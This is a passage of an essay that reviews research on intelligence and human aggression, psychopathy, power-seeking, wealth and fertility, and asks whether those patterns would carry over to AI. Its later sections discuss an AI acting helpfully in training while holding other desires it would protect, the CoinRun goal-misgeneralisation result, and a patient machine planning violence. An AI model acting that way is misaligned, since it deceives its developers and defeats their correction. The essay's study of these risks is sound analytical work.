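The distinction may also help explain why the correlations vary so much. *How impulsivity and intelligence are related to different forms of aggression* (2017) notes that several studies found little or no relation between intelligence and self-reported aggression. Most of them looked at direct aggression, such as hitting or shouting, which is often impulsive. Indirect aggression, such as spreading a rumour, usually comes after a delay, and an intelligent person could use that time to calm down, find another way to solve the problem, or plan the aggression more carefully.

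In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that humans seem both unusually gentle and unusually murderous because they have a low tendency towards reactive aggression and a high tendency towards proactive aggression. Chimpanzees attack members of their own community hundreds of times as often as people do. But humans are also very good at planning and carrying out ambushes, executions and wars.

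Wrangham argues that our ancestors domesticated themselves. A chimpanzee that is strong and hot-tempered can bully the others for years. Once humans had language, weaker men could agree in private to kill such a bully and attack him together at little risk. Wrangham thinks groups did this for at least 300,000 years, and that men who couldn't control their tempers therefore left fewer descendants. He compares the result to the tame foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred in Siberia by letting only the calmest animals reproduce. Domesticated animals often have smaller faces and teeth than their wild relatives, and Wrangham sees similar changes in human fossils.

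The evidence for this history is indirect, because we can't tell from a fossil skull with a small face who killed whom. Females could also have made males gentler by choosing calmer mates, which some researchers believe happened among bonobos. But if Wrangham is right, greater intelligence reduced one kind of violence by making another kind easier. On his account, humans were intelligent enough to talk and conspire, so they could plan the killings that made them calm.

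This claim is about the species and doesn't show that more intelligent individuals commit more planned violence than others. The evidence on individuals is thin and mixed. In Sweden, men convicted of robbery averaged 3.6 on the nine-point scale, slightly below the 3.8 for men convicted of assault and well below the 5.2 for men with no conviction for violence. If intelligent people preferred planned violence, robbers should have scored higher than men who committed assault, because robbery is violence used to obtain something. However, many robberies are badly planned, and the well-planned ones are less likely to end in a conviction.

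Violence against partners can be a sudden outburst or part of a long effort to control someone. Dolan (2026), in *Study links men's higher intelligence to fewer abusive relationship behaviors*, reports that more intelligent men are less likely to abuse or coerce their female partners. *A Meta-analysis of Cognitive Functioning in Intimate Partner Violence Perpetrators* found that abusive men who didn't misuse drugs scored about six IQ points below non-violent men, though this estimate comes from only three small studies. If much of this coercion is deliberate, higher intelligence may be linked to fewer planned acts of aggression as well as fewer impulsive ones.

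However, higher IQ seems to go with calculated forms of aggression such as manipulation, according to the forum summary of the 2026 review, which gives no figure. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies in which, among people with psychopathic personalities, the more intelligent may be more violent. Some of Oleson's participants also illustrate how intelligence can serve a crime. One was a management consultant with no criminal record who lost his job and, at 43, robbed a bank after doing what he called "a feasibility study" of the likely returns. The police caught him at his third bank, which he had already decided would be his last.

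Criminal records also leave out most of the planned violence that does the greatest harm. The defendants at Nuremberg, whose average IQ was 128, organised a war and the murder of millions, mostly without assaulting anyone themselves, so many of them would have looked harmless in peacetime assault records.

### Psychopathy and the dark triad

Personality tests come closer than crime figures to measuring what people want, and psychologists have used them to study three unpleasant traits known as the dark triad. Psychopathy involves a lack of empathy and remorse, often with charm, manipulation and crime. Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to manipulate others, with no firm moral standards. Narcissists feel superior to others and want to dominate them.

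Research has found a weak negative relationship between intelligence and psychopathy, as Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020) note in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits at age 48*. One might expect the opposite, since manipulating others successfully takes skill, and the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who gave psychopathy its modern description in 1941, credited psychopaths with good intelligence. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, a meta-analysis by Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), found a correlation of −0.07. At that correlation, a person with an IQ of 130 would be expected to be only 0.14 standard deviations less psychopathic than average.

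In *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, the psychologist Moritz Michels combined 143 studies and found no meaningful link between intelligence and psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism. This finding rests on much more evidence for psychopathy, with 192 separate results, than for the other two traits, with 15 each. Michels argues that people with these traits aren't the brilliant manipulators that some psychologists have imagined.

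The lack of a negative correlation matters more for the argument from human experience. If intelligence weakened the wish to dominate or exploit people, highly intelligent people should score clearly lower on these traits, but they are about as likely as anyone else to be callous or to want to dominate others. This is roughly what Zador and LeCun would predict. It also fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though it shows only that intelligence and these traits vary separately within the human range.

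Researchers usually measure narcissism and Machiavellianism by asking people about themselves, and a clever manipulator can see which answers look bad. If intelligent people hide these traits more successfully, they could have more of them than the tests show. Many studies of psychopathy avoid some of this problem by using interviews and criminal files, but they tend to recruit prisoners, who aren't typical of intelligent people with the same traits outside prison.

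Michels did find one small negative correlation, between intelligence and Factor 2 psychopathy. Factor 2 covers impulsive and antisocial traits, such as poor self-control and a history of crime, rather than coldness and manipulation. A surgeon with no remorse and excellent self-control would score low on Factor 2 and might never appear in crime statistics.

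## Intelligence, status and wealth among humans

People can gain power over others legally, by running a company or standing for parliament. If intelligence weakened the urge to dominate, highly intelligent people should tend to avoid such posts, but they are more likely than people of average intelligence to end up in charge. Most leaders are clearly above average in intelligence, though well short of the very top, which fits Zador and LeCun's view that people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

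In 2004, the psychologists Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples in a meta-analysis of intelligence and leadership. They estimated a correlation of 0.27, after correcting for measurement error and for samples that covered only a narrow range of ability. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) lists some of their separate results. Intelligence correlated at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, at 0.17 with how highly others rated the leader and at 0.33 with how productive the group was. Intelligence helps people become leaders, but a correlation of 0.25 means it accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in who does.

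### Politicians and chief executives

Swedish men who held higher political office had higher average scores on the conscription intelligence tests that Frisell and colleagues used to study violence. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of everyone who ran for a municipal council or parliament. On the nine-point scale, the average man scored 5.1, candidates who failed to win a council seat 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The average member of parliament was 0.84 standard deviations above the average man, which is an IQ of about 113, higher than roughly 80 percent of people.

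Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings to test whether privileged families explain this lead. The politicians outscored their siblings on cognitive tests by 70 percent as much as they outscored the whole population, so family background explains less than half of the lead.

Politicians still score lower than people in several professions that involve giving few orders. Dal Bó and colleagues compared the groups in 2011, when politicians' averages were slightly lower than over the whole period. The leadership score in the table comes from an interview in which a psychologist rated traits such as initiative, willingness to take responsibility and calmness under stress.

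| Swedish men in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Economists have the second-highest cognitive scores in the table and nearly the lowest leadership scores, which Zador and LeCun could fairly cite as support for their view. But doctors have the highest cognitive scores and match lawyers and mayors on leadership.

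Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* uses the same kind of data on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83 percent of men in cognitive ability. Fewer than a fifth of these executives scored in the top 5 percent.

That is weak support for Zador and LeCun, because there aren't many people in the top few percent to begin with. If intelligence made no difference, 4 percent of large-company chief executives would come from the top 4 percent of men. The actual figure was 17 percent, so a man in that group was about four times as likely as the average man to run a large company. Most people in power aren't among the smartest, but that doesn't mean the smartest avoid power. Similarly, most professional basketball players are under seven feet tall, although very tall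 men are far more likely than others to play professionally.

### Why more leaders don't come from the very top

Companies choosing a chief executive give more weight to non-cognitive ability than to intelligence. Adams and colleagues estimated the weights of three traits from the appointments in their data. Non-cognitive ability, which the military psychologists judged in their interview, had a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. By this estimate, an extra centimetre of height helped a man become chief executive about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

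Very intelligent people may also be less appealing as leaders. John Antonakis and colleagues gave an intelligence test to 379 mid-level leaders at private companies in 30 mostly European countries. Their average IQ was 111, as Fradera (2017) reports. Their coworkers rated their leadership, and the ratings rose with IQ up to about 120, then fell. One possible reason is that followers find it hard to understand a leader who is much cleverer than they are. If so, some brilliant people who want power don't get it because others won't follow them.

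Some able men surely don't want to run anything, but Adams and colleagues conclude that preferences alone can't explain why talented men don't become chief executives, since so many seem to have been trying. Among the men whose combination of the three traits was better than that of the median large-company chief executive, many were engineers, doctors or teachers. But about a third, or 18,000, had gone into management, and 3,610 of those were running smaller companies.

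### Income and wealth

Intelligent people also tend to get more resources, which are on Bostrom's list because they are useful for nearly any goal. In 2007, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined studies that had tested people's intelligence and recorded their later success. Intelligence correlated at 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. With a correlation of 0.20, someone with an IQ of 130 would be expected to earn more than about 66 percent of people. Parents' income predicts a person's income equally well.

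Strenze describes three explanations for these correlations. Intelligence may help people solve the problems that keep them from succeeding. A comfortable home may raise both test scores and earnings. Or schools and employers may use tests to decide whom to admit or hire, so that the score itself helps people succeed. Intelligence still predicts success when researchers hold parents' education, occupation and income constant, so a comfortable home can't be the whole explanation. None of the three explanations requires intelligent people to be more or less greedy than others.

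In a 2007 study of Americans born around 1960, the economist Jay Zagorsky found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, holding other factors constant. He found no clear link between IQ and wealth. This could mean that intelligent people care less about accumulating money, that they spend more, or that saving depends on habits an IQ test doesn't measure.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability rose with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. It was slightly lower in the top 1 percent of earners than just below it. This is something like what one might expect if the most intelligent people lost interest in money, since few of them would then be among the very highest earners. But Keuschnigg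 and colleagues had predicted the levelling off because they expected family background and early advantages that build on themselves to matter more than ability at the top.

Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and got nearly the same curve as in Sweden for the bottom 90 percent of earners. Above that, the Finnish curve became steeper, while the Swedish curve flattened. Finnish men at the 90th percentile of earnings were on average at the 68th percentile of cognitive ability, and those in the top 1 percent were at the 80th. A later study by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, with more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway, found the same steepening in both countries, according to Cowen (2024) in *IQ matters more at the very top*.

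Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. The Finnish figures include income from men's own businesses while the Swedish ones cover only wages, which may explain part of it. But if very intelligent people generally stopped caring about money, the effect should have shown up in Finland and Norway too. The results from the three countries also differ less than the shapes of their curves suggest. In all three, the highest earners average only about one standard deviation above the middle in intelligence, so most of them are bright but not exceptionally so.

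### Wanting power and holding it

All these figures measure what people have, and someone can hold power without having wanted it much. Dal Bó and colleagues cite research suggesting that most Swedish politicians enter politics because they care about policy or enjoy the company of others who do. Nearly all councillors keep their ordinary jobs and receive only a fee for the meetings they attend. A mayor, by contrast, has real power, high status and a salary in the top 5 percent, and some people presumably want the post for those reasons. Test scores and election results don't show which politicians sought power, status or money and which had other motives.

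Psychologists have tried to measure the wish for power directly. In one method, which David McClelland made famous, people write stories about ambiguous pictures, and researchers count how often the characters try to influence or impress others. A simpler method is to use a questionnaire. In 2001, Kim-Yin Chan and Fritz Drasgow asked soldiers and students in Singapore and the United States how much they liked to lead, and found that the answers correlated only weakly with cognitive ability.

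Results from the Finnish army's personality test suggest, if anything, that more intelligent men are more ambitious. The test has 218 yes-or-no questions and gives eight scores, including self-confidence and leadership motivation. Terviö combined the scores into one measure, weighted to predict earnings. Its correlation with cognitive ability was 0.41, which is strong by the standards of this research. But leadership motivation is only one of the eight scores, and recruits who want a good posting may exaggerate it.

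The best evidence for the opposite view comes from research on social dominance orientation, a preference for a society where some groups rank above others. People who score high on it tend to agree that some groups are simply inferior. In 2015, Emma Onraet and colleagues combined 67 studies of a broader set of attitudes that also includes authoritarianism and conservatism. They found that cognitive ability correlated at −0.20 with these attitudes and −0.19 with prejudice.

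A defender of the argument from human experience can reasonably cite these results, since they concern what people say they want and not only what they do. But wanting one's group to dominate is different from wanting to dominate personally. A ruthless executive may believe that no race or sex is superior and still want to defeat every rival. Narcissism is closer to the personal desire, and Michels found no meaningful link between narcissism and intelligence. Education may also explain some of the pattern, because students spend years among people who disapprove of open contempt for other groups, and may lose that contempt or learn to hide it.

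There is even less data on greed. Psychologists have had good questionnaires for it only since about 2015. Using one of them in a large Dutch sample, Karlijn Hoyer and colleagues found that greedier people had higher household incomes but were less satisfied with their lives. Few such studies include an intelligence test. Researchers can't use income to measure greed instead, because people can earn a lot by being good at a job they love.

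### Dominance and prestige

Even if intelligent people want rank as much as anyone else, they might get it more peacefully. Dominance is rank taken by force or threat, and prestige is rank that others grant for skill or knowledge. A gang leader has dominance, while an admired surgeon has prestige. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, who developed the distinction in 2001, argued that prestige is mainly human because humans learn so much from one another, and people defer to experts in exchange for the chance to watch and copy them.

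In an experiment published in 2013, Joey Cheng and colleagues tested whether both routes work. They put 191 students who didn't know each other into small groups and gave them a puzzle about a crew stranded on the Moon. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and matches, by how useful they would be to the crew. Each group then discussed the problem and agreed on a joint ranking. Cheng and colleagues measured each student's influence by how close the joint ranking was to that student's own first ranking. After the task, the students rated one another on dominance (for instance, whether they feared the person) and prestige (whether they respected the person).

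Students who scored high on either dominance or prestige had more influence over the result, though group members liked only the prestigious ones. In a second study, eye tracking showed that other people watching clips of the discussions looked longer at both types. Dominance therefore worked within minutes, even among university students on a task where knowledge should have mattered most.

There is good reason to expect intelligence to move people from dominance towards prestige, because intelligent people learn skills more easily and so can gain prestige more easily, while threats are as risky for them as for anyone else. The Swedish leaders fit this idea, since voters and company boards chose them. But nobody seems to have followed people over time to see whether those who become more skilled also become less domineering, so the idea is still mostly a plausible guess.

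People who made this move could still want rank as much as ever, like Ruth with her committees. Prestige can also bring the power to give orders. For example, an admired surgeon who becomes head of department can end other people's careers.

In experiments published in 2010, Jon Maner and Nicole Mead made volunteers the leaders of small groups and told some of them that they might lose the position. Most leaders did what was good for the group. But those who strongly wanted dominance and whose position was insecure kept useful information from the group and excluded a highly skilled member who might have replaced them. Leaders who wanted dominance just as strongly but whose position was secure behaved like the others.

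### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Comparing species can show whether rank-seeking depends on intelligence more broadly. Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives and separated from each other only one or two million years ago. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees across 18 communities, and one suspected killing by bonobos across four.

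Neither chimpanzees nor bonobos are clearly more intelligent. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave both species a large set of tests in 2010, chimpanzees did better with tools and physical causes, and bonobos did better at tasks that involved understanding others. Field data show that male bonobos are not very peaceful, so it is difficult to argue that social intelligence makes bonobos peaceful.

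Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) spent more than 9,000 hours following 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. They recorded every chase, charge, hit and bite. The bonobos had 2.8 times as many aggressive encounters with other males as the chimpanzees did, and three times as many that involved physical contact. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive towards females than male bonobos were. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more often.

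Mouginot and colleagues suggest that alliances explain the difference between males of the two species. About 13 percent of the chimpanzees' aggression involved males acting together, compared with 1 percent of the bonobos'. A male chimpanzee who picks a fight may also face his opponent's allies, and he could die. A male bonobo usually faces one opponent, so fighting is less dangerous and he can fight more often. Male bonobos have less chance of bullying females, who often outrank them and band together against them.

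The samples are small and come from one site per species, and other communities may behave differently. But they suggest that who fights whom depends on what the animals gain by fighting and who will join in. That fits Zador and LeCun's view better than the idea that intelligence calms animals. Like the elephant comparison, though, this evidence doesn't cover differences in intelligence within a species.

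Frans de Waal's observations at Arnhem zoo, described in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), suggest that a clever male chimpanzee may care just as much about status. An ageing male called Yeroen lost the top position to a stronger rival, Luit, and was no longer fit enough to win it back. He allied with a younger male, Nikkie, and together they overthrew Luit. Nikkie took the top rank but needed Yeroen's support to keep it, and Yeroen got more chances to mate than he had under Luit.

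## Intelligence and reproduction among humans

Reproduction looks like the clearest case of a drive that intelligence weakens. Natural selection favours creatures that leave descendants, yet in many countries people with high test scores have had fewer children than others. Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie (2018), in *A systematic review of the state of literature*, combined 17 sets of data and found a correlation of −0.11 between intelligence and number of children, with a stronger link among women than among men. (Much of this research comes from people who fear that average intelligence will fall as a result, a worry that goes back to the eugenics movement. Whether they are right has no bearing on what intelligence does to a person's drives.)

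The correlation of −0.11 between intelligence and number of children is about as weak as the one between IQ and aggression. In Sweden and Norway, where the data are best, more intelligent men tend to have more children.

### Britain and the United States

The British evidence comes from a study that has followed people born in Great Britain in one week of March 1958. Kanazawa (2014), in *Intelligence and childlessness*, combined their scores on eleven tests from ages 7 to 16 into one score, then looked at whether they wanted children at 23 and whether they had any by 47. At 23, women who intended to stay childless had an average childhood IQ of 105.5, compared with 99.9 for women who wanted children or already had them. The averages for men were 104.4 and 100.0. With an extra 15 IQ points, the odds of wanting children were 35 percent lower among women and 27 percent lower among men.

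By 47, the pattern remained only among women. An extra 15 IQ points lowered a woman's odds of having become a mother by 25 percent, or by 21 percent after Kanazawa controlled for education, earnings, religion, marriages and family background. In his simplest model, about 85 percent of women with an IQ of 100 became mothers, compared with about 75 percent of women with an IQ of 130. More intelligent men were just as likely as other men to become fathers, regardless of what they had said at 23 about wanting children.

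The answers people gave at 23 are the best evidence here for a weaker drive, because they record what people wanted. But even at an IQ of 130, about four in five people of either sex wanted children. When Kanazawa allowed for earnings, religion and family background, the link also shrank enough that it could have been chance, though he had to use a much smaller sample.

Kanazawa proposes that intelligence helps people adopt ways of life that our ancestors didn't have, including voluntary childlessness. He uses the same idea to explain why more intelligent people drink more alcohol and get drunk more often. He doesn't argue that intelligence weakens urges, and the drinking doesn't suggest weaker appetites.

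In *How Intelligence Affects Fertility*, Retherford and Sewell studied about 9,000 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. In their model, women with an IQ of 85 had an average of 2.85 children by their 35th birthday, compared with 2.53 for women with an IQ of 115. The figures for men were 2.41 and 2.23. The differences vanished when they compared people with the same amount of education. More intelligent people studied for longer, and each extra year of education was associated with 0.24 fewer children for women and 0.09 fewer for men.

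*The reproduction of intelligence* (Meisenberg, 2010) found that among Americans born around 1960, intelligence and number of children had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.24 for women and −0.03 to −0.07 for men, depending on race. At least three-quarters of the link among women was indirect, through factors associated with intelligence, mainly education and income.

### Swedish and Norwegian men

Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, matched birth records with conscription tests for 779,146 men, nearly all the Swedish men in those cohorts. Men in the lowest of the nine score groups, with IQs below 76, had an average of 1.41 children. Every group above the middle averaged between 1.87 and 1.89. In comparisons between brothers, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of about 100, and men in the highest group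 had 0.09 more.

Most of this difference comes from the lowest-scoring men, who were about twice as likely as average men to be childless. Above an IQ of 100, intelligence made little difference. These data give no sign that the drive to have children weakens as intelligence rises, but they also don't show that very intelligent men are especially keen to have them.

*Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2023), a newer study of 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981, also found a positive link between cognitive ability and number of children. The link stayed stable even as the average number of children per man, counted at age 40, fell from 1.9 to 1.5.

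Conscription tests rarely included women, and the pattern seems different for them. *Skills, education and fertility and the confounding impact of family background* (2019) estimates Swedish women's ability from their brothers' test scores. An extra 15 IQ points was associated with about 0.06 fewer children, a very small difference.

### Why the link changes direction

Part of the disagreement is about when researchers count the children. Among Swedish fathers, those in the lowest score group had their first child at 27.6 on average and those in the highest at 31. If Kolk and Barclay had stopped counting before the men turned 30, they would have found that the least intelligent men had more children. Heeney similarly found a stronger negative link in studies of people who hadn't finished having children. (The Wisconsin study stopped at 35, but Retherford and Sewell estimate that this captured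 about 93 percent of births.)

Education matters more for women because studying and starting a career take up many of their most fertile years. A woman who could earn a high salary also gives up more income if she stays at home. In the United States, men who earn more tend to have more children, while women who earn more tend to have fewer, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *More Money, More Babies, Part 2*. This conflict isn't inevitable, since *Education, gender and cohort fertility in the Nordic countries* reports that more educated women in those countries used to have fewer children, but that the difference has disappeared everywhere except Finland.

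Schooling may not be the real cause either. In Kanazawa's British data, allowing for education barely changed the link between intelligence and motherhood. Each extra year of schooling went with 0.04 fewer children among Swedish women in general, but only 0.01 fewer when twin sisters were compared, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Something that twins share must therefore explain most of the link between schooling and family size. Perhaps some parents care more about their daughters' education and others about having grandchildren.

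Contraception helps explain why the link has changed over time. Meisenberg describes an older theory that more intelligent people had smaller families in the early twentieth century because they were the first to use contraception, and that the link faded once everyone else used it too. The theory fitted Americans who had children during the postwar baby boom, when the link was close to zero or slightly positive. But the link turned negative again for people who had children after the 1960s. A 1978 study of married American women suggested that the most intelligent had fewer children because they used contraception more effectively.

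In *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?*, Kolk and Barclay (2020) found that more intelligent Swedish men earned more and were more likely to marry. Among men who had married, the number of children hardly varied with intelligence, except that it was slightly lower for those with the very lowest scores. Kolk and Barclay conclude that men with low scores have few children mainly because they fail to attract a partner for a stable relationship. Many of these men presumably wanted children.

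None of these explanations requires intelligent people to have a weaker drive to reproduce. If intelligence did weaken that drive, we would expect to see the effect in Sweden as well as in Wisconsin.

### Offspring and what people want

The number of children someone has is a poor measure of their drives. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but the drives that evolved were mainly a desire for sex and an attachment to the children they had. For most of human history, people didn't also need to want descendants, because sex led to babies and attachment kept the babies alive.

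Hardly anyone wants as many descendants as possible. A man who did would donate sperm at every clinic that accepted him, and very few men, intelligent or not, have any interest in this. Since people never had this drive, intelligence can't have weakened it.

Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children. A couple who use it for ten years may have as much sex as their great-grandparents did and never have a baby, so a low birth rate doesn't show that any desire has weakened. But many people also want children before they have any, and this wish may be partly inherited too. Kanazawa's finding about 23-year-olds is therefore some evidence that intelligence weakens a biological drive.

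### Intelligence and sexual behaviour

Testing whether intelligence weakens sexual desire requires measuring both, which few researchers have done. Most of the evidence is about teenagers' sexual behavior. *Smart Teens Don't Have Sex (or Kiss Much Either)*, a 2000 study of about 12,000 American teenagers by Carolyn Halpern and colleagues, found that more intelligent teenagers started both kissing and having intercourse later. However, teenagers with very low intelligence scores were also less likely to have had sex.

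People who start having sex later don't necessarily want it less. A girl who hopes to go to university has a good reason to avoid getting pregnant, and a studious boy may have few willing partners. Slower physical development doesn't seem to be the reason for the delay, since more intelligent people tend to reach puberty earlier (Dolan, 2025, *More intelligent people hit puberty earlier but tend to reproduce later*).

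In a 2011 study of 536 pairs of same-sex twins followed into adulthood, Paige Harden and Jane Mendle tested whether intelligence delays first sex. If it does, the more intelligent twin should usually have sex for the first time later than the other. But twins who differed in intelligence didn't differ in when they first had sex, so the link between intelligence and later sex came from differences between families.

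Abdel Abdellaoui and colleagues (2025) studied roughly 400,000 Britons aged 39 to 73, about 1 percent of whom had never had sex. Those people tended to be better educated than the rest, which a defender of the argument from human experience could cite. But they were also lonelier and less happy, so many of them probably still wanted sex. The study couldn't separate people who didn't want sex from people who had never found a partner.

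Kolk and Barclay found that Swedish men with higher scores were less likely to have children with more than one woman. This could reflect less interest in new partners, more stable marriages or more careful contraception. The evidence as a whole suggests that more intelligent people start later and perhaps plan more carefully, but it doesn't show that they want sex less.

### Contraception as a hope and as a warning

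Someone who expects machines to become peaceful can still find contraception encouraging. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans now routinely use contraception to prevent it. The biologist Richard Dawkins described this as a small rebellion against our genes. If humans can act against what selection favoured, perhaps a machine can outgrow any ambition it picked up in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the same fact as a warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare natural selection to the training of an AI, and leaving descendants to whatever the developers reward. Our ancestors' desires led to descendants only while their options were limited, and contraception ended that. People also invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up with desires that make it act helpfully in training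 but do something else once it can invent new options. (Like Omohundro's book-loving agent, it would also have a reason to protect those desires.)

The facts fit the warning better than the hope. People who use contraception still want much the same things as their ancestors did, and have more ways to get them. We also approve of contraception because we judge it by what humans want. If an AI departed from its training in the same way, the result would suit the AI, but we wouldn't get what we had trained it for.

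Human reproduction isn't a very clean example of training gone wrong, though. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, points out that there are now about eight billion people, which is a huge success by the standard of natural selection. Attachment to children has also largely survived both intelligence and technology. About 80 percent of the Swedish men in Kolk and Barclay's study became fathers, although they could easily get contraception.

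### Pope's reply

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and other essays, he argues that natural selection shaped human minds indirectly, through the genome, which sets up a brain that can learn and some circuits that make things like food and sex rewarding. Each person then acquires most of their particular values by learning over a lifetime. AI training directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour, so Pope considers it more like this lifetime learning than like evolution.

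Pope has a related answer to examples such as sweet food and contraception. People in a modern city keep learning as they do new things and find them rewarding. Someone who eats ice cream and enjoys it learns to want more. Pope takes the lesson to be that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad behaviour, which is much less alarming than the idea that its goals will change unpredictably when it encounters something new.

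Pope is right that these differences matter. Natural selection has no way of detecting that people have started using contraception, while developers can test a model, find that it has learned the wrong thing and train it again. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not have learned to value it. A language model's training data includes a great deal about honesty and kindness, so further training can at least build on those concepts. The history of contraception is therefore weak evidence about how likely AI training is to go wrong.

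But Yudkowsky and Soares's basic point is that rewarding a mind for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, which doesn't require the two processes to work in the same way. It can happen in a lifetime of learning too. Parents may reward a child for practising the piano every day and end up with an adult who likes applause and never plays alone. Pope's advice to avoid rewarding bad behaviour also assumes that developers can recognise it. If they reward answers that only look honest, the model may learn to produce more of them.

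AI training also provides direct evidence. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on the video game CoinRun, where it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to go to where the coin used to be.

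This experiment also gives Pope some support. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. Natural selection could not make such a correction. But the researchers could make it only because they knew that the agent might be learning to run right instead of looking for the coin.

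## Why the human pattern arises and whether its causes exist in machines

If intelligence makes people less violent, it must do so through some intermediate cause. The argument from human experience applies to AI only if that cause weakens the drive itself and would also act in a machine. The most likely candidates are self-control, patience, lawful ways to get ahead, a good upbringing and skill at cooperating. Most of these change only what people do about their drives. Upbringing may change the drives too, but a child's intelligence doesn't produce a good upbringing.

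### Self-control

*Childhood intelligence and the emergence of self-control* reports that more intelligent children tend to have more self-control. Childhood self-control in turn predicts adult crime better than IQ or social class does, according to *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, an overview of a project that has followed about a thousand New Zealanders since birth.

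A comparison of delinquent boys in Pittsburgh suggests what self-control changes. *Inhibition deficits of serious delinquent boys of low intelligence* (2007) describes 39 serious delinquents with low IQs and 149 with average or high IQs. The low-IQ boys had committed more offences and were more impulsive, but the groups didn't differ in empathy or feelings of guilt. The brighter offenders apparently had better brakes and no more sympathy. (With only 39 boys in one group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.)

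Experiments show that better control over impulses can matter a great deal, even when a programme does not aim to raise intelligence. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomised trials of Becoming a Man, a Chicago programme that tries to change how disadvantaged teenagers make decisions. Taking part cut arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 percent while the programme lasted. The researchers acknowledge that their data on the reasons are not ideal. They found no good evidence that the teenagers had gained self-control in general, but some sign that they had learned to slow down and ask whether their first reaction suited the situation. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed 999 high-risk men in Liberia, some of whom had received eight weeks of therapy. Ten years later,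 therapy had lowered antisocial behaviour such as robbery and drug selling by 0.2 standard deviations.

This is inhibition, as when Ruth still wants the post but doesn't make a scene. A language model has no adrenaline, so it may need less inhibition, and a reasoning model already does something like pausing when it writes out intermediate steps. But pausing helps only if second thoughts are better than first ones. A teenager who stops to think may remember that he doesn't want to go to prison, or that he doesn't really want to hurt the other boy. A machine with neither concern would still do what it was going to do, and the extra thinking would probably make it more competent at it.

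### Patience

Psychologists measure patience by asking people to choose between, say, $60 today and $100 in a year. Delay discounting is the tendency to prefer the smaller, earlier sum. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting, so more intelligent people are somewhat more willing to wait. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports that large studies since then have found correlations of similar size, between 0.17 and 0.31.

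There is little evidence that patience reduces violence, though it plausibly could, since the satisfaction of hitting someone is immediate and the legal consequences come months later. *Value preference in forensic population*, a review of research on offenders, covers two studies that followed men over time, with conflicting results. Among 213 men on parole who had drug or alcohol disorders, delay discounting (the tendency to prefer smaller, sooner rewards over larger, later ones) didn't predict violent crime or any other kind. A study that tracked the convictions of 411 males from age 18 to 56 found the opposite.

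Even if patience matters, it probably explains only part of the pattern. Suppose that, among equally intelligent people, patience lowers violence with an effect of −0.20 on the same scale (a fairly generous guess). The effect of intelligence on violence through patience would then be about 0.23 × −0.20, or −0.05, which is about half the weakest correlation between IQ and aggression in the 2026 review.

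A patient person can want the same things as an impatient one but be willing to wait longer for them. Developers can make a machine as patient as they like. In reinforcement learning, they do this by setting a single number, the γ in Turner and colleagues' definition of power. However, an agent that cares about the distant future also has more to gain from collecting resources early. Patience makes people less violent largely because police, courts and angry relatives punish violence later. A machine that expected no such punishment could be extremely patient and use the time to plan violence.

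### Lawful ways to get ahead

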